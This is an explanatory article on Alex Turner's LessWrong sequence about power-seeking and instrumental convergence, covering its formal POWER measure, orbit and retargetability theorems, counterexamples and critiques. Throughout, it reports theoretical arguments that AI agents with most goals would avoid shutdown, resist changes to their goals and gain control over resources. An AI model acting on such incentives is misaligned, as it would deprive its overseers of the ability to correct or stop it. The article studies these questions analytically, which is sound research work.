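# Alex Turner's sequence "The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence"

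## What the sequence contains and the ideas it starts from

*The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence* is a series of fourteen posts by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who developed its main results during doctoral work at Oregon State University. The posts appeared between December 2019 and early 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long history of writing on AI risk, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which is for research on getting AI systems to do what people want. LessWrong calls an ordered series of posts a sequence.

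The sequence examines an old claim that whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually do better by staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings. Writers on AI had argued this informally since 2008. Turner wanted to define power precisely enough to prove things about it, and then find conditions under which most goals favour having more of it. Two papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, present the formal versions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) covers agents that act optimally, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the argument to agents that do not.

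### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to protect themselves and their current goals, and to acquire resources. Take a system that always picks the action it expects to yield the most paperclips. If someone switches it off, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to prevent that even though survival isn't part of its goal. It has the same reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, so a broad range of them would probably take those steps.

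Turner's first post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, illustrates the thesis with a table of three utility functions. A utility function is a rule that says how good each outcome is according to the agent. One is about paperclips, one about blue pixels in a webcam image, and one about people looking happy. For each one, Turner asks whether it encourages an agent to resist shutdown, gain computing resources and prevent changes to the function itself. The answer is yes in all nine cases, although none of the three functions directly rewards those things. These answers rest on intuition, and three hand-picked examples cannot establish what most utility functions encourage.

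Mark Waser objected to the thesis in 2008, arguing that cooperation and trade also serve almost any goal, so intelligent systems would tend towards ethical conduct. The physicist Frank Tipler later argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of an agent that uses resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), to give such disputes a firmer basis.

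The universe in their model consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and a region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where humans live, but could do something there that produces more resources than it uses, such as building solar panels. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". They prove that if the lunch uses only resources the rest of the plan leaves free, the agent does at least as well by taking it as by leaving the region idle. Extra resources never hurt, since they only add to the available actions, and they help whenever the best plan includes an action the agent would otherwise lack the resources to take.

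In this model, Waser is right only while the agent gains more from trade than from force. Tipler's peaceful neighbours appear only if the agent's utility function puts some value on the state of the human region, and even then the region may not be safe.

But the conclusion is partly built into Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which has a pool labelled "resources" from the start. Under its rules, resources widen the agent's choices. Turner objected to this in the first post, asking what resources are and why an AI's utility function must depend on them. His second question is a little unfair, because the model's utility functions depend on the states of regions, and resources matter only through the actions they unlock. His first question remains a problem for the model, because what counts as a resource depends on the surroundings. Money gives a person more options in a modern economy,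 but it would be scraps of green paper to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Turner therefore dropped the label and assumed only an environment and some rule assigning numbers to its states, hoping that the usefulness of money, computing power or staying alive would follow from the environment's structure.

### Pac-Man as a decision process

Most of the sequence is set in Markov decision processes, or MDPs. Turner introduces them through Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player steers through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. The *state* is the whole game screen at one moment, and an *action* is a choice of direction. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so how Pac-Man got into a corner doesn't affect what can happen there. The outcome of an action may also involve chance. The first theorems also assume that the number of states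 is finite and that the agent can see the full state.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each state. The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, says how much later reward counts. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a discounted total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With a discount rate γ of 1/2, a reward ten turns away counts for about a thousandth of the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, it still counts for about nine tenths, and Turner loosely describes such an agent as caring a lot about the future. A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate when it always makes the choices that maximise total discounted reward.

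The on-screen score in Pac-Man is only one possible reward function. Turner keeps the maze, the ghosts and the rules, but replaces the score with a range of reward functions. One might reward a certain pattern of uneaten dots, and another might reward reaching the "game over" screen. He can then test the claim that most goals favour avoiding ghosts by asking for what share of reward functions the optimal policy avoids them.

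A reward function differs from a utility function, though both assign numbers to situations. In training, an algorithm uses reward to update the agent, and the agent need not want reward. This difference doesn't show up if one studies only optimal policies, which by definition get the most reward possible. It matters a great deal for trained systems, and Turner's later doubts start from it.

### The fourteen posts

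The first four posts are mostly about what power is and how one agent's power bears on another's.

1. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (December 2019), written with Logan Riggs, defines POWER, roughly an optimal agent's average success from a given state over many reward functions, and gives the first theorems. The text now online is largely a rewrite from December 2020.
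2. *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities* (August 2020) is the transcript of a short talk on what that definition gets wrong.
3. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (February 2020) connects power-seeking to catastrophe. It is older than the talk that precedes it in the sequence.
4. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (March 2021) puts several agents into one environment.

Two questions from the talk's audience recur throughout the later work. Turner (TurnTrout on the forums) describes a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Measured by optimal play, this person may be very powerful, because some bizarre series of twitches would probably exploit a weakness in the soldiers' brains and disable them all, but no human could find it. Turner therefore proposes measuring how well a particular way of learning and deciding would do at many goals, so that only opportunities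 within its reach count. He could not yet specify how to determine which opportunities are within reach.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then pointed out that any average over goals needs a weighting, and that a weighting made up mostly of strange goals, such as wanting to be switched off, would remove the tendency. At the time, Turner answered by treating all states alike, for instance by drawing each state's reward at random from the same range. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, asked about a network that has finished training on Atari games, which may have a goal somewhere inside it but can't simply be given a new one. Turner granted that picturing an agent as a procedure with a slot for goals was "more of a conceptual tool".

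Habryka's difficulty is the business of the next group, from mid-2021, which holds the main theorems about optimal agents.

5. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* argues that the world's workings, together with the agent's way of encoding observations and actions, settle which MDP it faces. An analyst cannot pick whichever model gives the desired answer.
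6. *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence* removes the need to treat all states alike and locates the cause in symmetries of the environment.
7. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes an extreme case where a clever AI with the wrong goal poses little danger, because the danger depends on the environment too.
8. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets For Optimal Policies* puts numbers on the tendency.
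9. *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* goes beyond the fully visible MDPs of the earlier results.
10. *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* restates the matter for preferences over gambles that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent behaves as if maximising expected utility.

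The work moved quickly in those months. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, another researcher's account of a month spent studying Turner's work, appeared around the time of the sixth post. It still lists as a conjecture that a larger difference in options would lead a larger share of goals to favour power. Turner presented a theorem of that kind two posts later.

The last four posts, from late 2021 onwards, mostly loosen the assumption of optimal choice.

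11. *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power: Instrumental Convergence Via Retargetability* covers agents that settle for any outcome that is good enough.
12. *A Certain Formalization of Corrigibility Is VNM-Incoherent* is a side branch. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction by humans, and the post argues that coherent preferences cannot deliver one strict version of it.
13. *Instrumental Convergence For Realistic Agent Objectives* deals with reward functions that register only certain features of a state.
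14. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* presents the paper by Turner and Tadepalli, whose range of decision-makers runs from optimal to random and includes agents that learn from experience. Their reason for the change is that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not come anywhere near optimal reward.

Turner's own website lists only eleven posts under this heading. There, the sequence's first and third posts belong to an earlier series, *Reframing Impact*, and the twelfth to a group of writings on corrigibility. On both sites, the doubts appear outside the sequence proper, in notes at the top of individual posts and in a separate essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. One such note, from May 2023, calls the first post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

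### From gaining power to doing harm

An agent can gain power without hurting anyone. Turner links power-seeking to harm in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, which reads: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. For an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, one tied shoe is a catastrophe. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for nearly everybody, whatever they value, and Turner thinks most human catastrophes are like this.

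Two claims support the conjecture. The first is that people's long-run prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future, since they can rebuild after most setbacks given energy, time and competence. The second, of which Turner is "fairly sure", is that an AI would realistically have a reason to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. Turner acknowledges exceptions to the conjecture. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and a goal of hurting people is catastrophic even without power-seeking. The conjecture covers only a single capable AI, not harms that arise from many systems acting at once.

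Turner argues for this conjecture but does not prove it. The single-agent theorems cannot prove it either, because their setting includes no one else for the agent to harm.

The multi-agent post starts to close that gap. Jacob Stavrianos wrote it up from a project under Turner's mentorship. It covers games in which every player draws a private goal at random, all choose their actions independently, and each player's reward depends on what everyone does. If σ is a fixed set of strategies, one for each player, then a player's POWER is the best expected reward that player could get by choosing freely while the others stick to σ, averaged over the goals the player might have.

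The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so that one player's gain is a loss to the rest. In such a game

POWER(1, σ) + POWER(2, σ) + … ≥ c,

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every player is already responding as well as possible to the others. The proof is short. Each player's best possible response earns at least as much as what the player actually does, and what the players actually do earns c in total.

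Chess illustrates the inequality. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, c is 0. When two beginners play, either could win by switching to perfect play while the other kept blundering, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. As both improve, each has fewer mistakes to exploit, and the sum falls towards 0. This surprised Turner, who had expected the sum to stay constant however badly people played.

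Stavrianos takes the theorem as a hint of a wider principle, "power-scarcity": as agents grow more capable, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. This principle fits the conjecture well, but the proof covers only players whose interests are wholly opposed. When all players share the same rewards, Stavrianos suspects that everyone's POWER can be at its maximum at the same time. People and an AI system with somewhat different aims would fall between these extremes, which the theorem does not cover. Even in a constant-sum game at equilibrium, the theorem fixes only the players' total POWER, and the division among them could be anything from equal to extremely unequal.

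## The case that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner first had to turn power into a number. In everyday speech the word often means the ability to achieve goals in general, and POWER follows that use: it is the reward an optimal agent could collect from a state, averaged over random reward functions and rescaled to a figure per time step. Turner and colleagues define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

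POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over random draws of R. The formula leaves out R(s), the current state's reward, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The later rewards have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and dividing by this weight gives the average reward per step.

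In Turner's standard example, an agent chooses between eating candy, eating chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays with its choice forever and collects the same reward at every step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An optimal agent chooses the state with the highest reward, which is 3/4 on average. (On average, n random points between 0 and 1 cut the interval into n + 1 equal pieces, so the highest point lies at n/(n + 1).) With two options the average is 2/3, and with one it is 1/2. More options therefore give the agent more POWER, though each new option adds less than the last.

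Now suppose the agent can take the candy at once or wait, and waiting leads to a choice between chocolate and the hug. The waiting state has a POWER of 2/3 and the candy state 1/2. Turner says one action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to higher POWER on average, so waiting seeks POWER compared with taking the candy. Because the definition compares actions, it doesn't require us to decide whether an agent is a power-seeker overall. For example, a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money has gained a lot of power and thrown it away, and we can describe each action without classifying the clown.

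Turner separately defines an action's optimality probability as the chance that it is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. If the agent gives future reward no weight, it compares only the candy state with the waiting state, and each is better for half of reward functions. If it weighs future reward as much as immediate reward, only the final state matters. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are reached by waiting, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

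The same reasoning applies to larger cases. In one of Turner's examples, a Tic-Tac-Toe position, five moves end the game at once and a sixth keeps five other endings within reach. For an agent that cares enough about the future, the sixth move is optimal for half of all reward functions and each of the others for a tenth. Turner and colleagues also use a small grid world from a standard AI textbook, in which the agent can settle in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. As the discount rate approaches 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. This holds no matter how elaborate the steps needed to avoid it are, because such a patient agent loses almost nothing by the delay.

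Beal and Smith had found a similar effect in computer chess. They gave an engine an evaluation function that assigned random values to positions, and it still played better the further ahead it searched. Branches with more possible continuations are more likely to contain a very high random value, so the engine favoured positions where it had many legal moves, which tend to be good positions in chess.

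### Where more POWER is not the better choice

The original version of Turner's first post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. This claim was false. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results behind it.

In the counterexample, an agent can go up to a state where it stays for ever, or go right, through two intermediate states, to a choice between two final ones. Only going right leaves the agent a further choice, so any reasonable notion of power favours it. But going up is more likely to be optimal if the discount rate is 0.12 and each reward falls below x with probability x², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. Going up earns the same random reward at every step, while going right earns a weighted average of several, which is less likely to be near the top of the range.

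An early version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives the probability that going up is optimal as about 91%, and Turner's post repeats the figure, but it cannot be right for this set-up. If c is the weighted average from going right, a single draw exceeds it with probability 1 − c². The mean of c is at least 2/3, so going up can be optimal at most 5/9 of the time, and at a discount rate of 0.12 the calculation gives about 51%. The example still refutes the blanket claim, but only narrowly.

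The final version has a more lopsided example that assumes only uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the action leading to less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The state with more POWER gives access to everything the other does, plus one more final outcome. Visiting it is optimal only when that extra outcome is the best of the three, because the other two can be reached sooner through the other state.

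Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the claim with conditions under which it does hold. If swapping states can turn every course open to the agent after action B into one open to it after action A, without changing the rest of the environment, then A tends to be optimal and to seek POWER, at any discount rate. This condition is demanding because the part of the environment that A leads to must contain a copy of the part that B leads to, and leading to more states isn't enough.

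The theorems require less when the discount rate is near 1. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, which may be a single state or a cycle it repeats forever. If the long-run patterns available through A include a copy of those available through B, the agent tends to end up in one of A's. So agents that maximise average reward tend not to settle in any given state. Such a robot probably won't idle forever at the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so these agents tend to avoid it altogether.

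### From random rewards to orbits

The early theorems assumed that rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution. Real goals don't arise like that, so Habryka's question about weighting remained open. Turner spent about half a year looking on and off for a way to drop the assumption, and found one in the symmetries that the proofs already used.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by rearranging its values among the states. Suppose candy, chocolate and the hug get the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in some order. Candy gets the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four, so waiting is best for a patient agent in 4/6 of the orbit. The proportion is the same for any three different values.

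The general argument starts from a reward function that makes candy strictly best. Swapping the values of candy and chocolate gives a function that makes chocolate best and so favours waiting. Different candy-favouring functions turn into different chocolate-favouring ones, so every orbit has at least as many members that favour waiting as members that favour candy. In the 2021 theorems, "most" means that for at least half of the functions in any reward function's orbit, the action with more options is at least as good as the alternative.

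Turner compares the advance to Minesweeper. The older theorems were like learning that half the tiles hide mines. All the mines could still be on the right, and a careful player could avoid them by staying on the left. The orbit theorems are like learning that at least one of every tile and its mirror image hides a mine.

More options make the majority larger. Suppose the options behind action A contain n separate copies of the options behind B. Then there are n different swaps, one for each copy. Take the k members of an orbit that strictly favour B. Each swap turns them into k members that strictly favour A, and no two swaps produce the same member, because each puts the best option in a different copy. So at least nk members favour A, and the orbit has at least k + nk members in all. B can be strictly better for at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, which leaves at least

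n/(n + 1)

for which A is at least as good. With candy against chocolate and the hug, n is 2 and the share is 2/3, as before. Turner calls this a scaling law. It counts only whole copies, so if staying alive offers 51 final states and dying offers 2, the guarantee is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the true bound is 51/53.

A share of an orbit is not the probability that an AI system will have a goal of that kind, because people choose goals for reasons. Turner accepts that they are far more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems have no bearing on how hard it is to avoid power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour.

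The theorems extend to beliefs about goals. Habryka's weighting includes many agents that want to be switched off, but most permuted versions of it favour survival. This only partly answers Habryka, since a person may have good reason to prefer one weighting to its permutations.

One natural way to weight reward functions is by simplicity, halving the probability for every extra bit needed to describe them. Turner proved that power-seeking functions keep some share of the probability under this weighting, since one can describe such a function by describing one that doesn't seek power and adding a swap. But the guaranteed share halves with each bit needed to describe the swap. Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, suggested in a later discussion that the results would be much the same under such a weighting, but withdrew this when another commenter pointed out that describing the swap could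 easily take more than 100 bits. That would multiply the guaranteed share by less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, leaving almost nothing. Turner expects the true share to be much higher, because many different swaps would work, but has not proved it.

### What the objective ranges over

The strength of the tendency also depends on what the agent's goal can distinguish. Turner shows this with an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 time steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it begins by flipping the first pixel, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects the image.

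Suppose first that the agent's utility function assigns a value to each complete series of images, which Turner calls an observation history. Dying leaves one possible history, while flipping the second pixel leaves 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶. By the scaling law, surviving is at least as good as dying for at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the variants of any utility function. The effect is also very large if an action merely limits the agent to two pixels from then on. That action would keep about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ histories, and the full set has room for more than 10¹⁸¹ copies of those.

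The tendency is much weaker when rewards are for individual states. Turner shrinks the image to 2 by 2 pixels, which still leaves more than 10²⁹ possible histories if the agent survives. But for an agent that maximises average reward, only the final image matters. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, so 16/17 of reward functions favour survival. Strictly, the fraction should be 8/9, because the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step and so can end on only half of the images. Turner concluded that giving a powerful planner a random utility function over histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function.

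The tendency disappears if the utility function can also depend on the agent's own actions. A dead agent's choices no longer change the image, but they still produce different action-observation histories, so there are exactly as many histories after dying as after surviving. Swapping the two sets therefore pairs every variant that prefers survival with one that prefers death. An optimal agent with a randomly chosen utility function of this kind would appear to twitch at random.

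The environment is the same in all these cases, so its structure alone cannot produce the tendency. The tendency also requires goals that don't depend on certain details, such as which buttons the agent presses after it dies.

### Who decides what counts as a state?

A commenter, Ofer, argued that the results depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. A single state in the diagram could stand for a million states that look alike to us, and then most reward functions would favour going there. In Pac-Man, for example, the "game over" screen might stand for more endings than the rest of the game has.

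Turner once thought so too, but later concluded that how the game works and how the agent encodes it determine which states exist. Saying that the "game over" screen is really a vast number of states is a claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false for an ordinary Pac-Man player. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Turner agreed that designs differ, but said that which design someone has built is a matter of fact.

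I think this is where the simple form of the objection ends, but Ofer had a harder one.

Adding a log of all the agent's actions to any environment, with no other change, means that no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The diagram becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, so all states have the same POWER and most reward functions no longer favour keeping options open. It seems absurd that a log could make survival less useful.

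Turner answered that the log changes which goals are possible. A reward function can now reward any sequence of actions, and most of the possible functions do reward particular sequences. If the original goals, which don't depend on the log, are carried over, they favour survival as much as before. Ofer replied that the real world may already keep such a log, for example in security camera recordings. Turner objected that a camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imaginary log keeps recording.

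Turner's argument is stronger for shutdown, since a computer that is off makes no choices to record. Ofer's is stronger for an agent that keeps running but has lost its influence, perhaps because someone has locked its robot body in a box. Its movements in the box still leave traces, and a goal could in principle depend on them. We can conclude that the agent would rather be outside only if we assume that its goal is about something other than those traces. That assumption is reasonable for most goals people would think of giving an AI, but it doesn't follow from the environment.

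### Options that cannot be ranked

Even when everyone agrees on the states, it may be impossible to say which of two positions is more powerful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves this for agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees. The setting has no discounted rewards, and the utility function can assign any values to the final outcomes. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). His "random agents" have utility functions drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

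Part of the result supports Turner. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run some risk to get there. Real choices rarely look like this, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also allows outcomes to be swapped, much as Turner does. He finds that a random agent still favours the wider range as long as the smaller range, once rearranged, lies inside the wider one without touching its edge.

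The ranking fails outside such cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the boost, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. We can't predict which position a random agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

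Turner's POWER assigns a number to every state, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions, and the detour example shows that an agent may still not choose the state with the higher number. Tarsney's argument doesn't affect the orbit theorems because they apply only where one set of options contains a copy of another. For the same reason, they don't cover choices like the one between the veto and the boost.

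Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best position an expected utility maximiser could be in, whatever its goals, and coming close is nearly as good. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power would therefore be tempted to try under most goals, unless the attempt required large sacrifices or the agent already expected to do very well without it. In a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope to come close to absolute power and seeking power is risky, the convergence thesis may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

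## The case that the tendency does not depend on optimal decisions

Turner's theorems about POWER and orbits concern agents that always choose the best option open to them, which no trained system does. Until the summer of 2021, Turner believed that the argument for power-seeking needed such agents, but in his post on satisficers that November, he argued that it does not. An agent with more power can bring about more outcomes, and there are more ways to choose something from a large set than from a small one. Besides these two facts, the argument needs only a decision procedure that someone can redirect by changing an input, such as the utility function.

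In the post's example, a robot called Frank must choose a cherry, an apple or a banana. The cherry stands for what an agent can get without gaining power, and the apple and banana stand for what it can get by gaining power. This choice has the same structure as the one between candy, chocolate and a hug, so the same swaps show that the apple or the banana is at least as good as the cherry for at least 2/3 of every orbit.

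Now suppose Frank always takes the fruit with the lowest utility. The share is still 2/3, although Frank does as badly as possible by its own utility function.

### What retargetability means

Turner and Tadepalli turn this observation into a definition. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that an agent picks an outcome from the set X when its decision procedure has the setting θ. The setting may be a utility function, a reward function or anything else with parts that one can rearrange. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

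if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

In other words, one and the same swap turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B.

The simplest theorem follows from the same counting argument as for optimal agents. Applying φ to each member of an orbit that favours A gives a member that favours B. Different members give different results, because undoing φ recovers the original. So at least as many members favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements each do this and their results never overlap, at least n times as many members favour B as favour A, which is the scaling law.

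This proof doesn't use the concept of utility. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a Pac-Man player whose behaviour depends on a number from 1 to 6. At setting 1 the player runs into the ghost, and at the other five it survives to reach a cherry or an apple. Swapping 1 with any other number turns the fatal setting into a safe one, so the player is retargetable from death to survival. A "stubborn" player, by contrast, runs into the ghost at every setting. Rearranging the settings doesn't change what it does, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

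The definition of retargetability includes some players whose settings have no effect. A player that picks one of the three endings at random qualifies because it never favours death, so there is nothing to redirect. A player that always survived would qualify for the same reason. The definition also doesn't require B to be the larger set. If five of the six settings led to the ghost, the player would be retargetable from survival to death. The theorem therefore follows almost directly from the definition, and it is harder to show that a decision procedure people care about meets that definition.

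### Which decision rules qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove that a number of standard rules do. Apart from maximisers and minimisers of expected utility, they cover the following:

- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks an option of expected utility u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), so better options are likelier but not certain. The "temperature" T sets how random the choice is.
- A satisficer picks at random among all options whose expected utility reaches some threshold.
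- A best-of-k sampler draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- A quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility and picks from the top fraction, with probabilities that follow some base distribution. The proof assumes a uniform base, which treats all options alike.

Suppose the three fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that Frank takes the apple or the banana. Each column covers two of the six orders.

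| Rule | Cherry worth 10 | Cherry worth 5 | Cherry worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Best of 2 draws | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8/9 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Turner and Tadepalli give the same figures for the first four rules, with Pac-Man's endings in place of fruit. They say in the caption that two thirds of the variants strictly favour the larger set under each rule. This is wrong for the satisficer, where only a third do and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds, since no variant favours the cherry. On average across its row, every rule in the table takes the apple or the banana exactly 2/3 of the time.

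All these rules depend only on the expected utilities of the options, not on what the options are. Suppose such a rule gives the cherry a probability p, higher than the apple and banana have together. If the cherry and the apple swap utilities, the apple gets probability p and the cherry gets the apple's old, smaller probability. The apple alone is then more likely to be chosen than the cherry. The same reasoning covers any such rule, including odd ones such as picking the plan whose expected utility is closest to a randomly generated number. It also covers mixtures, such as tossing a coin to decide between satisficing and Boltzmann-rational choice.

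The larger set must still contain copies of the smaller one. In reply to a reader, Turner gave a case where counting options isn't enough. Suppose Frank can have the cherry for certain or take one of two gambles. One gives a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the banana, and the other reverses the odds. If the fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximiser takes the cherry whenever it is worth 10 or 9, which is four of the six orders. Even when the cherry is worth 9, the better gamble is worth only 7 on average.

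Turner concluded that agents of this kind are hard to align because they are easy to redirect, and therefore easy to get wrong, rather than because they maximise too hard. Telling an AI to settle for any plan that yields at least 100 paperclips may not help much if most such plans involve gaining power first.

How far this counts against satisficers and quantilizers in practice depends on their design. Turner's satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable option. The theorem doesn't cover one that takes the first acceptable plan it finds, because its choice depends on search order as well as expected utility. People who propose quantilizers usually want a base distribution of behaviour they already trust, such as what a human might do, rather than a uniform one. Turner worries that users would probably rerun such a system until it did something interesting, so the base would have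 to be safe even when restricted to interesting plans.

### Random outcomes and random actions

Random choice tends to lead to power-seeking when an agent picks an outcome at random and then acts to reach it, but not when it picks each action at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random soon dies, whereas one that picks one of the game's final states at random and steers towards it will usually have to beat the first level on the way. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

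The difference can reverse the prediction. The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that scores the moves themselves tends to choose one of the other four and die. An optimal procedure that scores where the player ends up tends to climb down.

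The theorems therefore assume an agent that can carry out what it chooses, but the agent needn't know every option. Turner suggests that the theorems still apply to a planner with limited knowledge, provided that the power-seeking plans it knows contain copies of the other plans it knows. This partly answers the worry about the person facing a dozen soldiers, because a winning series of twitches would no longer count if the person didn't know it.

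### Training as a decision procedure

A training process takes a reward function and produces a policy, with some randomness. One can treat the whole process as a decision procedure, where f(X | θ) is the probability that training on the reward function θ produces a policy that ends up in X. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, even though power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces.

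Turner's criterion for training has three conditions. B must contain n copies of A. The set of reward functions must include every permuted variant of its members. And when a permutation of the reward puts a copy in A's place, training must reach that copy at least as often as it reached A under the original reward. If all three hold, then in every orbit the reward functions that make B the likelier result outnumber those that make A likelier by at least n to 1. Turner points out that researchers could test this in simulation. If training a simulated robot to run right produces a policy that runs right, swapping the rewards for left and right should produce one that runs left.

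Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for a very simple learner that has 100 trials to choose among five actions. Each action's reward is fixed, so the learner knows its value after one try. It mostly repeats the best action found so far but explores with probability ε. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1% if it explores a fifth of the time. It therefore behaves almost like a maximiser, and for any four of the actions, it is more likely to choose one of them than the fifth under at least 4/5 of the reward assignments in each orbit.

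That result depends on every action being easy to try. Turner describes a learner with a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split equally between candy and a hug. In any realistic amount of training, the learner won't find the chocolate, however large its reward, so the symmetry fails.

*Montezuma's Revenge* poses a similar problem on a larger scale, since the player has to collect a key before it can leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli first consider a perfect planner that gets reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions lead the planner to leave. They then restrict the reward to a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, and prove that these reward functions favour leaving at least three times as often as staying.

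For learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli give only an informal argument. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published tests, so it never picked up the first key. Changing the weights on items it never reaches cannot change what it learns, so no choice of weights can retarget it away from the first room. Next they imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two weights sends it after the sword. This step is weaker than it looks, because by their own account such a player could finish with both items. Having both beats having only the key for any positive weights, so a fully competent learner would leave the first room without any swap. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, to be more retargetable still.

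Turner and Tadepalli trained no agents for this analysis, but it supports the modest claim that an algorithm too weak to reach an outcome cannot show a tendency towards it. They speculate from this that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. In 2022, they attributed the lack of power-seeking in real systems to a lack of competence rather than incentive.

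### Ways out

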